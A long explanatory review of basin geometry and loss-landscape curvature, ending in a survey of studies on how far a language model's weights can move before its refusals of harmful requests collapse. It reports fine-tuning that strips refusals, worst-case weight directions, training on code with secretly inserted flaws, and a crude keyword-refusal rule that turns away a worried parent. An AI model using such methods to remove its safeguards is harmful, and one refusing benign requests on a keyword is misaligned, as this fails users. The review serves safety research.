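Groisman (2026) proved in *The Tentacles Landscape* how far the head extends for a slightly different ring. In the usual model, the pull between two neighbors weakens once they are more than a quarter-turn apart. In Groisman's version, the pull keeps growing until they point in opposite directions. The number of turns q then stays constant as the ring settles, so the starting state determines the final attractor through its value of q. A push takes the ring out of its basin as soon as it makes some pair of neighbors point in opposite directions.

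Suppose all the hands start out pointing the same way, and measure a push by the square root of the sum of the squared angles, in radians. The most efficient way to leave the basin is to turn two neighbors a quarter-turn each, one clockwise and one counterclockwise. This takes a push of length

π/√2 ≈ 2.2

regardless of the number of oscillators, n. The largest ball that fits inside the basin around this attractor therefore has the same radius in 500 dimensions as in a million.

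A random push of length λ spreads over all n hands and turns each by about λ/√n. The difference between two neighbors then changes by about √2 × λ/√n. The ring has n neighboring pairs, however, and the largest of n such random changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. Setting this largest change equal to π gives the distance at which a typical random push first leaves the basin:

λ ≈ (π/2)√(n/ln n)

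| Oscillators | Shortest push that leaves the basin | Typical random push that does | Typical turn per hand in that random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 14 | 36° |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 52 | 30° |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 420 | 24° |

(The random-push figures use a formula that becomes exact only as n grows without limit.)

Whether extra dimensions help this ring depends on the disturbance. They make no difference against an attacker who chooses the direction of a push. They help a great deal against a random push of fixed total length, but hurt slightly against noise that shakes every hand by a fixed amount, because a larger ring has more pairs of neighbors and the noise has to break only one of them.

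The gap between a random push and the worst one is similar to the √n gap for a linear classifier, but smaller. At a million oscillators it is a factor of about 190, compared with 1,000 for the classifier. The gap is smaller because the ring has a boundary for each pair of neighbors, and a random push is more likely to cross at least one of these than to cross the classifier's single boundary.

Groisman also proved that the in-phase basin takes up about √(6/(πn)) of the space. This share falls from 6% at 500 oscillators to 0.14% at a million, but the shortest push out of the basin stays the same length. So a basin's small share of the space doesn't show that its attractor is fragile.

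The proof also confirms that the basins have tentacles. A straight line from an attractor to a typical random state crosses about n/4 basin boundaries, or about 125 for a ring of 500. Groisman relies on this count rather than on how often the line re-enters each basin, because a line that keeps wrapping around a two-dimensional space also re-enters basins repeatedly. No one has yet proved how far the head of each basin extends for the usual sine coupling.

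### Deeper but smaller basins

Changing the couplings can make an attractor more stable in one sense and less stable in another. In *Deeper but smaller*, Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2023) studied a ring of 83 oscillators, each coupled to the two nearest on each side. They added three-way couplings, so that each oscillator also responded jointly to pairs of these neighbors. Twisted states were stable up to 11 turns with pairwise couplings alone (under 30% of the possible twisted states) and up to 33 turns with strong three-way couplings (over 80%). The in-phase state also recovered faster from small disturbances in networks with random three-way couplings.

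The basins, however, took up a much smaller share of the space. The team started the ring from 100,000 random states at each coupling strength. Every run ended in a twisted state when there were no three-way couplings, but when those couplings were strong, almost every run ended with some or all of the oscillators frozen in a disordered pattern. The researchers suggest that runs end in disordered states largely because these far outnumber the twisted states, of which the ring has only 83.

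"Smaller" here refers to the share of random starting states, and an attractor that loses share may still be hard to push out of its basin. For example, the twisted state with 12 turns is unstable without three-way couplings. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened these couplings, the surrounding region that led back to this state grew on a two-dimensional slice, even while disordered states took over nearly everything farther away. Three-way couplings would therefore appear to help if the ring were tested only by nudging it, but to hurt if it were tested only from random starts.

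Basins also need not shrink when higher-order interactions are only moderately strong. Wang, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure*, studied the same ring, using 160,000 random starts for each setting. Up to a threshold strength, almost every run still ended in a twisted state, and the share of runs reaching each twisted state hardly changed. Past the threshold, disordered states dominated, as before. Stronger pairwise couplings raised the threshold.

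To measure the depth of the basins below the threshold, the team added random noise of strength D and timed how long the ring took to jump to another attractor. For weak noise, theory predicts that

ln(average escape time) ≈ constant + barrier height ÷ (2D²)

so a plot of the logarithm of the time against 1/D² should be a straight line, with a slope that gives the height of the barrier. The plots were close to straight, and the slope rose as three-way couplings got stronger. An escape time that depends exponentially on the barrier can become very long after only a modest change in the couplings. Part of this gain probably has little to do with three-way couplings in particular, since Wang and colleagues found that stronger pairwise couplings deepened the basins too. Any stronger restoring force will resist the same noise for longer.

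Three-way interactions worked better in dense associative memory because the learning rule set every coupling to support a chosen memory. On the ring, the three-way couplings all have the same form and support no particular state, so they stabilize unwanted patterns along with the wanted ones.

### When maps of basins are wrong

Where there is no proof, researchers map basins by computer, following many starting points downhill and recording where each one ends up. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) showed that the usual methods can assign almost every point to the wrong basin. Most earlier studies of packed particles used optimizers, programs that reach a low point quickly by building up momentum or estimating the curvature of the surface. These shortcuts can carry the system over a ridge into a different basin.

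The team compared two popular optimizers with a slower program that accurately follows the downhill path. In packings of soft disks, the optimizers' accuracy fell exponentially with the number of disks. Beyond about 64 disks, the optimizers almost never found the right basin. On a map of 640,000 points for 128 disks, neither identified the correct basin for any point. The optimizers' maps looked like scattered specks, a pattern that had led some researchers to conclude that the basins were fractal, with ever finer detail at smaller scales. The accurate maps showed smooth basins of measurable size.

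The errors also made basins look too small in some tests and too large in others. When Suryadevara and colleagues started from a random arrangement and moved the disks a short distance, the optimizers often placed the new arrangement outside the original basin when it was still inside. But when the team measured the whole volume of some basins, which were larger than average, the optimizers overestimated it by counting outside points as inside. The optimizers were accurate only when the starting point was very close to a minimum. These findings cast doubt on some of the details in the 2016 study by Martiniani and colleagues, which shares an author with the newer paper and used one of the same optimizers, although the newer maps also show basins with long tentacles.

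The team warns against using supposedly fractal basins to explain why neural network training is sensitive to its starting point. The problem is a little different for neural networks, because developers train them with optimizers that use momentum and large steps. A basin map made with the actual training method can predict where training will end, but it may still misrepresent the loss landscape.

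### Couplings that are not random

Real ecosystems don't follow May's bound. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* covers 116 food webs and reports that stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of species pairs that interact or the variability of their interactions. It attributes this to the large differences between real food webs and random ones.

One difference is that effects come in pairs. If foxes eat rabbits, then rabbits help foxes and foxes harm rabbits. Suppose the two effects within each pair have correlation ρ. For large random systems, the stability condition becomes

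μ > σ√N × (1 + ρ)

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* proves that predator–prey networks can be stable at any size if the effects that predator and prey have on each other are negatively correlated strongly enough. With μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and a correlation of ρ = −0.9, the limit rises from 100 species to 10,000. When species compete or help each other, the two effects tend to have the same sign, which makes the system less stable than May's bound suggests.

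Stability also depends on how the connections are arranged. *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2020) sorts 7,387 interaction matrices, built from both real and artificial networks, into three classes. Growth eventually destroys stability in the first class, as in May's model, and produces it in the second. In the third, stability depends on the details of the system. *Origins of Instability in Dynamical Systems on Undirected Networks* (2025) gives an example of growth reducing stability in a common type of network with a few heavily connected hubs. Going from 200 to 1,500 nodes narrowed the range of stable settings because the largest hub gained more connections.

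Training sets a network's couplings far more deliberately than any of these processes. May's bound describes typical random systems, so it is poor evidence that a large trained network will be unstable. It doesn't rule out rare stable systems, and a search through billions of weights may well find them. Chaudhuri and Fiete's error-correcting memory network is one large system that stays stable. But selection protects only against disturbances that affected what was selected, and training on ordinary prompts does little to make a network resist edits to its weights.

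Groisman's result may be more relevant, because the difference between a random push and the shortest one doesn't require random couplings. It arises because the ring leaves its basin as soon as any one of many local conditions fails. If a chatbot's refusal likewise depends on many separate conditions, extra dimensions would help it survive random noise but leave a deliberate attack as easy as before. If the conditions are redundant, as in a repetition code, an attacker would have to break many of them. Every pair of neighbors in the ring is equally hard to break, but the conditions in a trained network surely vary in strength, and the weakest one would set the length of the shortest push.

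Groisman notes that the equations for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, resemble those for coupled oscillators. This is only an analogy, and the time scales differ. A basin is defined by where a system ends up if it runs forever, but a token in Llama 3 8B passes through only 32 layers. A disturbance to the token's activations that would eventually fade could therefore still change the model's next word.

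## Do saddle points make trained behavior unstable?

Saddle points are unlikely to make trained behavior unstable, because training usually gets past them. A saddle point has zero slope, with some directions leading up and others leading down. On a random surface in many dimensions, almost every point with zero slope is a saddle point. If training ended at one, a small push might move the network away from what it had learned. A network's sensitivity to weight changes depends mostly on a few steeply curved directions. A separate worry is that weights can drift along the many nearly flat directions without any change in tested behavior.

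### Telling a minimum from a saddle

Take a network with two layers and a single weight in each, a and b. It multiplies its input by both, and it has to learn to answer 1 when the input is 1. Its error is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The slope is zero at the point where both weights are 0 and everywhere on the curve ab = 1, where the error is also zero.

The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, shows how the surface curves. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. For this network the diagonal entries are b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each comes with a number, its eigenvalue, that gives the curvature in that direction. After a small move from a point with zero slope,

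change in error ≈ ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …)

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue and δᵢ is the distance moved along its eigenvector. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every direction leads up and the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. An eigenvalue of zero means the surface is flat in that direction, at least to this approximation.

At a = b = 0 the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so this point is a saddle. The error falls if both weights grow together and rises if one grows while the other becomes negative. At a = b = 1 the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The 0 corresponds to the flat direction along the curve ab = 1, where doubling one weight and halving the other doesn't change any of the network's answers.

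### Why random surfaces have so few minima

If the signs of N eigenvalues were separate coin tosses, all ten would be positive about once in a thousand tries for N = 10. In a random symmetric matrix this is far rarer, because the eigenvalues effectively repel one another and spread out on both sides of zero. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that for bell-curve entries and large N

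chance that all N eigenvalues are positive ≈ exp(−(ln 3/4)N²) ≈ exp(−0.275N²)

This gives about 10⁻¹² for N = 10. The formula keeps only the leading term, so it is rough for small matrices. At N = 7 it gives one in 700,000, but Dean and Majumdar quote a fit to simulated matrices that gives about one in 11 million.

People often apply this result directly to loss landscapes, which overstates how rare minima are. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) shows that at the zero-slope points of a smooth random surface, the eigenvalues keep their usual spread but can all shift up or down together. A large enough upward shift makes every eigenvalue positive, so the point is a minimum, and the chance of that falls only as about e^(−N). This is about one point in 22,000 for N = 10 and one in 10⁴³⁴ for N = 1,000. Ben Arous and colleagues'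 formula for random systems gives the same rate when the coupling is purely gradient and there is no damping.

Zero-slope points lower on the surface have fewer downhill directions. Below a certain depth, measured from the average height, nearly all zero-slope points are minima. By Bray and Dean's formula, only about 2% of directions typically lead down from a point at 90% of that depth. Training moves networks toward low points, so this part of the theory is more relevant to trained networks than the overall count.

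### Saddles in real networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddles were a more likely cause of stalled training than poor local minima, which many researchers blamed at the time. They tested Bray and Dean's predictions on small networks, using images of digits and everyday objects shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels so that they could compute the whole Hessian. They used Newton's method to find points of zero slope, since it moves toward saddles as readily as toward minima. For the digits, they started 100 searches near weights from training runs and another 100 from random weights.

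The points lay close to a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rises with the error. However, the eigenvalues were not spread out as the random-surface theory predicts. Many were near zero, which means that broad plateaus surround these points.

A plateau can look like a minimum to someone watching only the error. When Dauphin and colleagues trained a deep network to compress and reconstruct digit images, ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0, though it had not reached a minimum. They then switched to a method that moves quickly along weakly curved downhill directions, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

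This is good evidence that saddles slow training down, but weak evidence that finished networks are unstable, because the same curve shows that points with low error have few downhill directions.

### How gradient descent leaves a saddle

Near a saddle, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, a displacement in the downhill direction grows by 10% per step, while one in the uphill direction shrinks by 10%. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has zero probability of landing there.

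*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent on a smooth surface, with a random start and small enough steps, almost surely ends at a local minimum or keeps descending without limit. The proof requires every saddle to be "strict", which *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) defines as having at least one negative eigenvalue. Real networks may not satisfy these conditions. Many use units called ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and so put kinks in the surface.

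The theorem also doesn't limit how long the escape takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that almost certain convergence can be slow. In the two-weight network, making the starting weights a thousand times smaller adds about 70 steps to the escape.

Even if a network did stop at a saddle point, it would stay there after training because its weights are frozen. If someone moved the weights a short way in a downhill direction, the training error would fall. Changes to the weights damage what the network learned mainly when they are in directions with large positive curvature, which minima also have. Negative curvature matters more if training resumes, since the network's behavior may then change as its error falls.

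### Learning in stages

When the starting weights are very small, training can pass near one saddle after another. At each saddle, the network does as well as it can with few working parts. The error stays level for a long time, then drops sharply as the network adds another part and moves toward the next saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes a "low-rank bias" in the escape from the first saddle, where the layers begin with very few independent patterns.

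A behavior that looks settled during a plateau may therefore change when the loss next drops. This is a form of instability, but it occurs while training is unfinished. It is unclear how common it is. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that such sequences of plateaus and drops occur in networks without nonlinear units and in some two-layer networks, but they have not proved this for the whole of training in deeper networks.

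### The curvature of trained networks

Measurements of the Hessian near the end of training usually show a few large positive eigenvalues, a great many near zero and some slightly negative ones. Until recently, most of these measurements came from small image networks. The full Hessian for Llama 3 8B would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers working with language models estimate only some of the Hessian's properties.

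Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They found negative curvature throughout training, but after the early phase it was typically less than a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature. If the loss surface had the same curvature everywhere, the weights would diverge along the directions of negative curvature at any step size. Training stayed stable, so the curvature must change within a short distance.

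A much larger model appears to behave differently. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) reported "extremely large negative eigenvalues" in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev used short Wikipedia passages and just ten rounds of an approximation method, and they call the result only indicative. They also don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on, and the weights may well lie on a steep slope when the text is unfamiliar.

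Small samples can also exaggerate curvature. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) measured a language model's curvature on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training samples, and both the largest eigenvalue and the amount of negative curvature grew as the sample shrank. Cai and colleagues designed their method to avoid this bias, so their result is better evidence of what training produces, though only for models far smaller than today's leading ones.

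The eigenvalues near zero are more troubling for trained dispositions than the negative ones. Suppose the two-weight network has a third weight, c, which multiplies a second input that was 0 in every training example. Training never changes c, and no test where that input is also 0 will reveal its value. When the second input is 1, however, c affects the answer. Later training could likewise change how a chatbot responds to unfamiliar requests without affecting its answers in the developer's tests.

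### The edge of stability

The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the step size. Each step multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the sharpness. If λ is larger than 2/η, the weights overshoot the bottom of the valley by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, this happens when the sharpness is above 200.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training tends to raise sharpness to this limit. They used gradient descent on the full training set instead of the usual small batches. Sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, while the error went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they cut the step size so that the limit rose from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately began climbing again. With extremely small steps, one image network's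 sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

Large steps therefore keep training out of valleys too narrow for the steps to stay in, so the network ends up somewhat tolerant of weight changes in its steepest directions. Developers usually shrink the steps toward the end of training, which weakens this effect.

The same thing seems to happen in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) estimated sharpness by finding the smallest step that would make the error rise. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the estimate fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested five language models by adding random noise to their weights. The noise changed the models' predictions more at later checkpoints,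 which the paper attributes to the steps shrinking as training progressed.

Cai and colleagues found that their language models often trained at the edge of stability, but could leave it permanently after a large enough cut in step size. Such a model is stable at its new, smaller step size, but it may be more sensitive to a disturbance of fixed size than it was before the cut.

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose less in wider networks, which have more weights. This suggests that high dimensionality helps robustness, but the experiments used small image networks, and the size of the rise also depended on the task and the number of layers. None of these studies measured refusal or honesty directly. Sharpness is calculated from the average error over a dataset, so a disposition that affects only a few examples could be much more or less sensitive than the average.

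### Independent features make a narrower valley

Writers on an AI safety forum have used the Hessian to argue that a valley gets narrower as a network relies on more independent features. A feature here is anything the network computes from its input and uses in its answer, such as whether a prompt mentions poison. Suppose the network weighs k features and adds them up:

answer = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

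If training minimizes half the average squared error, the Hessian's entry in row i and column j is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the training data. When two features are always equal, the network can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing its answer, so the loss is flat in that direction. Replacing the duplicate with an independent feature removes this flatness.

From the minimum, the weights can move up to √(2ε/λ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ before the error rises by more than ε. With ε = 0.005 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.1. If each weight could otherwise lie anywhere within 1 of its best value, each additional independent feature of this size would cut the share of acceptable weight settings by a factor of at least ten.

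This complicates the argument that many constraints make a behavior stable. While training continues on the same data, having more independent constraints means that training pulls the weights back toward the trained state along more directions. Once training stops, this pull is gone, and the added curvature only means that a smaller change to the weights can spoil the behavior.

Redundancy can protect a behavior against noise in a network's activations while making it more sensitive to noise in the weights. Suppose a network replaces one feature with 100 copies and gives each a hundredth of the original weight. If independent noise disturbs the copies, most of it cancels, and the error in the output is a tenth as large as with a single feature. If independent noise of a fixed size disturbs each weight instead, the error is ten times larger than with a single feature.

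### Broad valleys can hold the wrong behavior

The Hessian can't distinguish a direction that is completely flat from one that curves up very gently. An error of w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, as does an error that doesn't depend on w at all. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the breadth of a valley in a way that separates them. The volume of weight settings whose error is within a small ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

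volume ∝ ε^c

where c is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight, c is ½ if the error is w², ¼ if it is w⁴ and 0 if the weight has no effect. In the sum of features above, each independent feature adds ½. A low coefficient means a broad valley, which the theory treats as a simple solution.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a central result of this theory to AI alignment. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives each region of weight space a probability based on the data. For n training examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

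n × error + c × ln n

A simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one when data are limited. Suppose the intended behavior has c = 150, and a cruder one has c = 100 but an error 0.01 higher. The cruder behavior wins until there are about 55,000 examples. If both fit the training data equally well, the cruder one wins with any number of examples.

For instance, a chatbot could learn to refuse any request that contains the word "poison" instead of judging whether its answer would help a poisoner. The first rule is simpler, so it might well occupy a broader valley and survive more noise in the weights. But a chatbot that followed it would refuse a worried parent who asked about poison, and would help a poisoner who used a different word. It is less certain that training favors such shortcuts for this reason, because gradient descent does not sample weight settings according to their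 Bayesian probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the resemblance between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling as a hypothesis.

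## How far can a model's weights move before its behavior changes?

Random noise can move a language model's weights a long way before the model stops refusing harmful requests, but fine-tuning can stop the refusals while moving the weights much less. Several teams have tested this by changing a model's weights and then giving it harmful requests.

### Refusal under random noise

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chatbots with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights, and moved the weights along it by a fraction α, so α = 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their length. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

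Peng and colleagues found that all four models they tested kept refusing harmful requests while the weights stayed near their starting point. Beyond a certain distance, refusal collapsed abruptly. The researchers called the region where refusal held steady a "safety basin". It was wider in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than in the one with 7 billion.

The model could still be competent after its weights had moved far enough to make it unsafe. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama 2 correctly calculated a company's spending over two years, but it also began writing a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but failed the calculation. At α = ±0.5, it produced gibberish, which was counted as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. The far ends of these plots are therefore little evidence about safety, but the plots had a similar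 shape when a separate AI classifier judged the answers.

Peng and colleagues summarized each model's region in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate), for random α between −0.5 and 0.5

The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. VISAGE subtracts this rate from 100 for each noised copy of the model and averages the results, leaving out any copy whose rate is 100%. If three copies have rates of 0%, 20% and 100%, the score is the average of 100 and 80, which is 90. Because of this exclusion, VISAGE measures a region's depth better than its width. A tiny region could score 100 if the rate were 0% everywhere inside it and 100% everywhere outside.

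The team proposed using VISAGE to predict how well safety survives fine-tuning. Llama 2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna (85 versus 73), and after both were fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, it answered slightly fewer harmful requests (85% versus 89%). This fits the prediction, but the difference is small and involves only two models. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. Removing the system prompt cut one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

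### Random and worst-case directions at equal length

Chen and colleagues tested more abilities. They scored Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights on general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and AdvBench safety. They measured noise by its scale σ, the typical change to a single weight. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise at scale 0.003 has a total length of 0.003 × √(7.6 billion), or about 260.

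Small random changes to the weights left most scores unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge up to a scale of 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

The flat region grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear flat region, and the region for the 32-billion model was nearly twice as wide as for the 7-billion one. This width is measured per weight, and the larger model has over four times as many weights, so the total length of noise it tolerated was about four times as great. High dimension may not explain all of this difference, because larger models are also better at the tasks. Chen and colleagues found wider regions for easy tasks than for hard ones, so a model that answers correctly by a larger margin may simply need more noise before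 it fails.

To find the most damaging direction, the team repeatedly adjusted a weight change to do more harm while keeping its length fixed. Every ability they tested collapsed in every model, even at the smallest length they tried. An even smaller change in that direction might therefore be enough to cause a collapse, but the experiment doesn't show how small.

From a sample of 100,000 random directions, the paper also concludes with 99% confidence that over 90% of such directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at scale 0.01. At scale 0.02, the figure is 65%. The exact scale is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper puts the size of the same model's region at 0.003. This kind of sampling also can't rule out a disastrous direction, since a random draw would almost never land near it.

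The perfectly flat floor also depends on scoring each answer as pass or fail. When Chen and colleagues instead scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to answers, the surface was smooth. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to refusing a request, and always chooses the likelier response. If noise cuts this to 60%, the model still refuses and its score doesn't change, though it is now much closer to complying. This may be why Peng and colleagues saw ability decline gradually where Chen and colleagues saw a plateau.

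Chen and colleagues argue that such a threshold is only part of the explanation. They asked nine copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with noise added to its weights, for a plan to hack a government database. All nine refused, although several worded their answers differently from the original model, so the noise had changed which tokens were most likely. This suggests that a model can still refuse when noise changes its wording, though the evidence comes from only one prompt.

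### Why training might find wide regions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) asked why trained networks do well on new data when so many weight settings fit the training data but fail on other data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, they attributed wide regions in weight space to a "blessing of dimensionality". *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already linked good solutions to large basins of attraction.

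Huang and colleagues showed that it is easy to find weights that fit the training data but do badly on new data. They trained a network to get its training examples right and a set of extra examples wrong. On photographs of house numbers, this network and a normally trained one both scored 100% on the training data, but on new photographs the normal network scored 97.1% and the other scored 28.2%. The network with the lower score was in a narrower valley of the loss.

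The difference in width looked modest on a plot, but a valley's volume grows as its width to the power n, where n is the number of weights. One network that Huang and colleagues trained had 269,722 weights. In a network of that size, a valley 1% wider in every direction has 1.01²⁶⁹⁷²² times the volume, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶ times, so a random search would practically never land in the narrower valley.

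To estimate volumes, the team picked 3,000 random directions from a minimum, measured the distance r in each to the point where the error passed a cutoff, and averaged rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) showed that this method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The average depends almost entirely on rare directions in which the region extends unusually far. With 269,722 weights, a direction in which it extends 10% farther than in the rest contributes about 10¹¹¹⁶⁴ times as much, and 3,000 random draws can easily miss every such direction. The oscillator basins with long tentacles pose the same problem.

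Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the bias this introduces. They still found that networks that had merely memorized their training data occupied smaller regions of weight space, so the ranking by Huang and colleagues seems to hold even though the early volume estimates don't. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of drawing random starting weights that behave like the trained model at about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The region generally shrank as language models trained, which fits the earlier conclusion that the more a model learns, the less its weights can move without changing its behavior.

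*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, however, that each good solution can occupy a small region of weight space as long as there are many of them. Training would then find one easily, but a small change to the weights could still ruin it.

*Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) moved networks away from a minimum and then retrained them to test whether they would return. The weights returned immediately to minima that generalized well, but when displaced from bad minima, they first moved farther away. A good minimum can therefore attract the weights while training continues on the original data.

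### Fine-tuning falls between the extremes

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and stretched each weight change to the same length as their random noise. The change that produced the developer's long-context version had much the same effect as the noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a direction with a narrower stable region. Ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

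They also tried training data in which an assistant secretly inserts security flaws into code. Earlier researchers had found that such data makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. The safe region was much narrower along the direction for this data than along the direction for a matching set of secure code, but general knowledge was equally robust along both.

Chen and colleagues pre-trained a model with 127 million weights and then fine-tuned it on a different collection of web text. A fine-tuning change of length 1.1 raised the error on the original text from 3.05 to 4.90, while random noise about 100 times longer, at 113, raised it only to 3.13. Once length is taken into account, these results contradict their argument that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise because its purpose is to improve the model. A fine-tuned model therefore isn't safe merely because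 it lies within the distance at which random noise does little damage.

Early studies found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through the harmless Alpaca data raised a chatbot's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2 answered 95% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but still refused nearly all such requests when they added 100 examples of safe behavior to the training data.

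In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures for fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca examples, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Before this fine-tuning, they trained some copies on 10,000 extra examples of refusing harmful requests.

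| Harmful requests answered | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The extra refusals test the argument that many constraints make a behavior stable. Ten thousand of them removed every failure on the test, but they gave Llama only modest protection against training on 100 harmless examples, and gave Qwen none when all the weights could change. We would expect this if the refusals depend on a shared mechanism that a single change can disable. Guo and colleagues found signs of such a mechanism. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the damaged Llama model at the start of its answer restored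 97% of its lost preference for refusing.

The damage was also easy to undo. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusal brought the rate back to zero. For the Llama model with extra refusals, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 60% to 2%. The model had apparently kept most of what it needed to recognize a harmful request.

These training runs were fairly harsh. The standard Llama model's general knowledge score also fell, from 69% to 55%. But Qwen's fell only from 74% to 70%, so a model can lose much of its tendency to refuse without losing much ability.

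Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used smaller training steps and got milder results. After fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another harmless dataset, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13% of harmful requests, up from 2%. But its VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, which suggests that a model can still refuse most harmful requests after losing much of its tolerance for further disturbance. Fine-tuning on examples that required large weight changes, often questions with very short answers, reduced the score to 48.8, while examples that required moderate changes reduced it only to 65.5.

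### How harmless training reaches sensitive weights

If refusal is sensitive to only a few directions, a random change to a large model's weights will mostly miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result, then explains how fine-tuning could still reach those directions. Even if training starts out at right angles to them, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend its path into them.

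Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose the new task needs to change x, and refusal depends on y. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning error is

x + cxy

At the start, the slope is 1 along x and 0 along y, so training moves only x. After a short time t, x is about −t, and the slope along y has become −ct. Training moves downhill, so y starts to grow and reaches about ½ct². If the damage to refusal is ½λy², it comes to

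damage ≈ ⅛λc²t⁴

Damage along the curved path grows as the fourth power of training time t, so doubling t multiplies the damage by 16. Damage from a push straight along y would grow as t², which is larger at first. A developer who checked only the first few steps could therefore miss the curved path's effect.

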